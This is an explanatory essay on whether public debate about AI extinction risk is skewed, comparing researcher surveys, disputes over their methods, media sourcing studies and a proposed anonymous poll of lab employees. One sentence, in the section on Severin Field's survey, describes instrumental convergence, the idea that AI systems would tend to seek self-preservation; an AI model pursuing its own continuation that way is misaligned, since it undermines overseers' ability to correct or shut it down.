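Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die has a strong reason to speak publicly. A researcher who thinks the idea is absurd has less reason, because she has no bill to promote and would gain nothing by taking time from her own work to rebut other people's forecasts. This is a selection effect rather than a chilling effect, since it would skew the debate towards alarm even if nobody were afraid to speak. Frightening claims may also spread further than calm ones, as the attention to Coxon's posts suggested.

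People who attend events about AI risk can be far more worried than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, though the two groups also differed in other ways, the wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime. A reporter who looked for opinions at such events would get an unrepresentative sample.

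But people who are not alarmed about AI risk do speak publicly. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, has put the risk below 1%. Companies also advertise AI every day as useful and safe. A scientist who gives an interview about a new AI medical tool implies that nothing terrible is about to happen, though nobody would count her as part of the debate about risk.

Fear of punishment is strongest among several thousand lab employees. AI researchers who work elsewhere are far more numerous, and many of them have no reason to speak. Public debate could therefore underrepresent both lab employees who are alarmed and outside researchers who are not.

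### What researchers say when asked

Anonymous surveys reach people who would never volunteer an opinion, and give them little reason to fear the consequences. The best known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it by writing to everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by a team at University College London, which drew its sample from researchers with papers in an online archive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a standing panel of experts.

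| Survey | Date and sample | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023, 2,778 researchers | 15% | Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024, 4,260 researchers | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
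| Severin Field | Published February 2025, 111 experts | About 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026, expert panel | Standing panel, so not comparable | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

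One newspaper could accurately report that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, while another could accurately report that only 3% name it as their greatest worry. The results are compatible because the first comes from an AI Impacts question about probabilities and the second from a UCL question about priorities. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may think it nearly certain that fake videos will disrupt elections, and so name misinformation as her greatest worry.

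The 3% is also a narrow measure of concern. Another 4.0% of the answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about unspecified safety problems and 1.0% about human disempowerment. Together with the 3%, these categories cover at most about 12% of the answers. Some of the 10.6% who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered pandemics. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

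The UCL team concluded that researchers' varied opinions were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The survey shows how varied the opinions are, but the team would also have needed to measure what the public was hearing to show that they were drowned out. Tech Brew also points out that the researchers answered before reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) arrived.

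### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Several prominent researchers think the AI Impacts survey exaggerates alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers had left the leading AI ethics conferences out of the survey. Critics also noted that the survey's funder, Open Philanthropy, supports work on existential risk.

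Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have decided whether to take part because of their views on extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone left in protest. She also said that money for this work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please a funder. Her most persuasive evidence is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%, a result that activists rushing to take part cannot have produced.

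But the headline result is more sensitive to non-response than this suggests. On a related question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The median for everyone invited would be below 5% if fewer than about 48.6% of non-respondents would have said the same, a gap of only about nine percentage points. The gap would have to be far larger to make such concern rare. Even if only 30% of non-respondents shared it, about a third of all the researchers invited would share it.

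Known biases in who answered skew the survey's results in both directions. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, though only about 10% of respondents described safety as a particular interest. People who had done their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to answer, and those who did gave a median risk of 10%, compared with 5% for people educated in Europe or North America. Their lower response rate would make the survey's overall risk estimate too low.

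The wording of the question affects the results at least as much as who answered. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. That can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, yet the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. In another study they cite, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Small differences between surveys therefore mean little, and the 5% median is better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than that they think its probability is exactly 5%.

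### Worried and calm at the same time

The speaking-rate calculation divides experts into the worried and the rest, but many hold views that fit both groups. In the AI Impacts survey, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. On a separate question, 55% of respondents said concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A journalist could therefore quote the same researcher as either a worried expert or a reassuring one.

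Severin Field found the same overlap. In his survey, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In his sample, 63% knew nothing about "instrumental convergence" or little more than its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people may read about the subject because they are already worried. When Field gave people short passages to read, some of which argued that AI is dangerous, their opinions barely changed. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics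 doubt the risks because they haven't heard the arguments.

Whether the public is more alarmed about AI than experts also depends on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. But when O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 British poll, they found that 28% of the public and only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI as a whole, but less likely to expect a major disaster.

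Another pair of recent results seem to conflict because they use different definitions of catastrophe. Axios describes a 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 1% for the same year, assuming rapid progress. But the first study counted anything that killed more than a million people or did $100 billion of damage, while the second counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity.

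### The missing lab employees

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for the staff of frontier labs, whose silence matters most to the argument. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% in both universities and industry, which makes a huge gap between the two unlikely, but "industry" includes people who build recommendation systems for shops or software for car makers. The survey reached some people connected with the labs, including three who agreed to be thanked by name: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Pavel Izmailov and Tomasz Korbak, both of whom OpenAI later dismissed. However, it invited only people who had published at the chosen venues, and many of those who train and secure a lab's models publish nothing.

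In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Researchers at companies were more likely than the rest to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Severin Field's survey also found that people in industry agreed more strongly than academics that the risks are overstated, though at most 18 respondents worked in industry. Frontier labs probably don't resemble the rest of industry, since more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed July's letter on pacing. If they did, these results would favour the view that people who stay silent are relatively unworried about AI's risks.

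O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to get worse. They warn that as companies take over more of AI research, commercial secrecy could make it harder to hear from researchers at all.

### Whom journalists quote

Experts who feel free to speak still need somebody to quote them. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published in December 2019, examined how often major news outlets mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The ten specialists mentioned most often in each country received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the specialists in each country were never mentioned.

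Fear probably doesn't explain most of these absences. Journalists told the researchers that, under deadline, they went back to people who had already given them usable quotes, and some admitted reusing quotations from other articles. The Reuters Institute accepts that some academics are reluctant to talk to the media, but attributes most of the pattern to how journalists work. If so, removing every contractual restriction on researchers would change newspaper coverage less than one might hope.

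Ties to industry predicted coverage better than anything else the study measured. The 16% of specialists with such ties received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Companies have large press offices, but they also hire academics who are already famous, so the study could not establish whether the ties or the coverage came first. Scientific standing, measured by citations, made no detectable difference to coverage. The ten most-cited specialists in America received less than 4% of the mentions.

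Coverage since the release of ChatGPT looks similar. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles from the first three months of 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Academics and campaigners appeared less often, usually as sceptics or contrarians, and one article introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

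Both studies report whose employees are quoted in the news, but neither reports how worried those people were about catastrophe. Companies dominate the coverage, yet industry sources include both Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of disaster at 25%, and executives who call such talk nonsense. It is therefore unknown whether the dominance of companies makes the news too calm.

Journalists also quoted women roughly in proportion to their number. Only 6% of the specialists in the Reuters Institute's sample were women, and they received 6.7% of the mentions. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* examined 4,132 sources in Spanish articles and found that 23.59% were women. That is close to the share in news of all kinds, about one in four according to The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men*. Quoting more women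 might still change the coverage a little. Women in the AI Impacts survey generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and 8% of women in the UCL survey named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

### Outside the United States and Britain

Most studies of how the media cover AI look only at American or British news, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which lists Austria, Germany and Australia among the exceptions. Surveys of researchers cover more countries. Respondents to the UCL survey worked in 92 countries, but the questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of those who named a country, or about 300 people, were in China. If 3.4% of them named existential risk, that would be about ten people, too few for a useful comparison with other countries.

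The higher median among researchers educated in Asia suggests that many of them privately take the danger seriously. It cannot show what they feel able to say at work, because the survey did not ask whether respondents withheld their views, and many people who earned their first degree in Beijing or Delhi now work in California.

Some senior Chinese academics warn about AI risk in public. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a 2024 article in *Science* about managing extreme AI risks. Their prominence gives them some protection, so their example is weak evidence about what a junior engineer at a Chinese lab could safely write. She would have to consider her government's reaction as well as her employer's. She might hide alarm if officials took a warning as criticism of a national priority, or hide doubts about the risk if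 officials had endorsed the warning. The evidence from the American labs can't show which is more common.

### How to measure the skew

Measuring the skew directly would require comparing what lab employees believe with what they say in public. An independent pollster could send every employee of a lab a private link and ask for their p(doom), using a fixed definition and date, and whether they had softened or withheld it. A separate team, without seeing the answers, would collect each employee's public statements about AI risk from the past year. A third party would match the two files by code number, delete the names, and publish totals only for large groups.

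The results would include the rates at which worried people and everyone else speak publicly, which are missing from the calculation above. For people who had given a figure in public, the results would also show how far it differed from their private one. The same data could show whether audiences are right to treat a lab's spokespeople as typical of its staff.

Many employees would reasonably refuse to take part, because until someone deleted the names, a file would link each of them to their private opinion, and a company could use it to hunt for leakers. A safer version would keep no names and ask each person whether they had spoken publicly about AI risk in the past year. This would still give both speaking rates, but it would rely on people's memories, and researchers could not check private estimates against public ones.

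The pollster could use randomised response for the most sensitive question, whether someone has kept quiet for fear of punishment. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, then answers yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of employees say yes, about 50 percentage points come from those who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, which means that about 20% of the staff have kept quiet out of fear. Nobody could tell from a single yes whether that employee was one of them.

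A low response rate would ruin any of these designs. For example, a lab might have 2,000 employees, 40% of them very worried, with 5% of the worried and 10% of the rest having spoken publicly. If 15% of the staff responded, as in the AI Impacts survey, the sample would include about six worried employees who had spoken and 18 others who had, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. With a 60% response rate there would be about 24 and 72, enough to detect the difference with some confidence. Even then, the most frightened employees might be the least likely to answer. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing how often respondents and non-respondents had posted publicly about AI risk, but only in the version of the study that keeps names.
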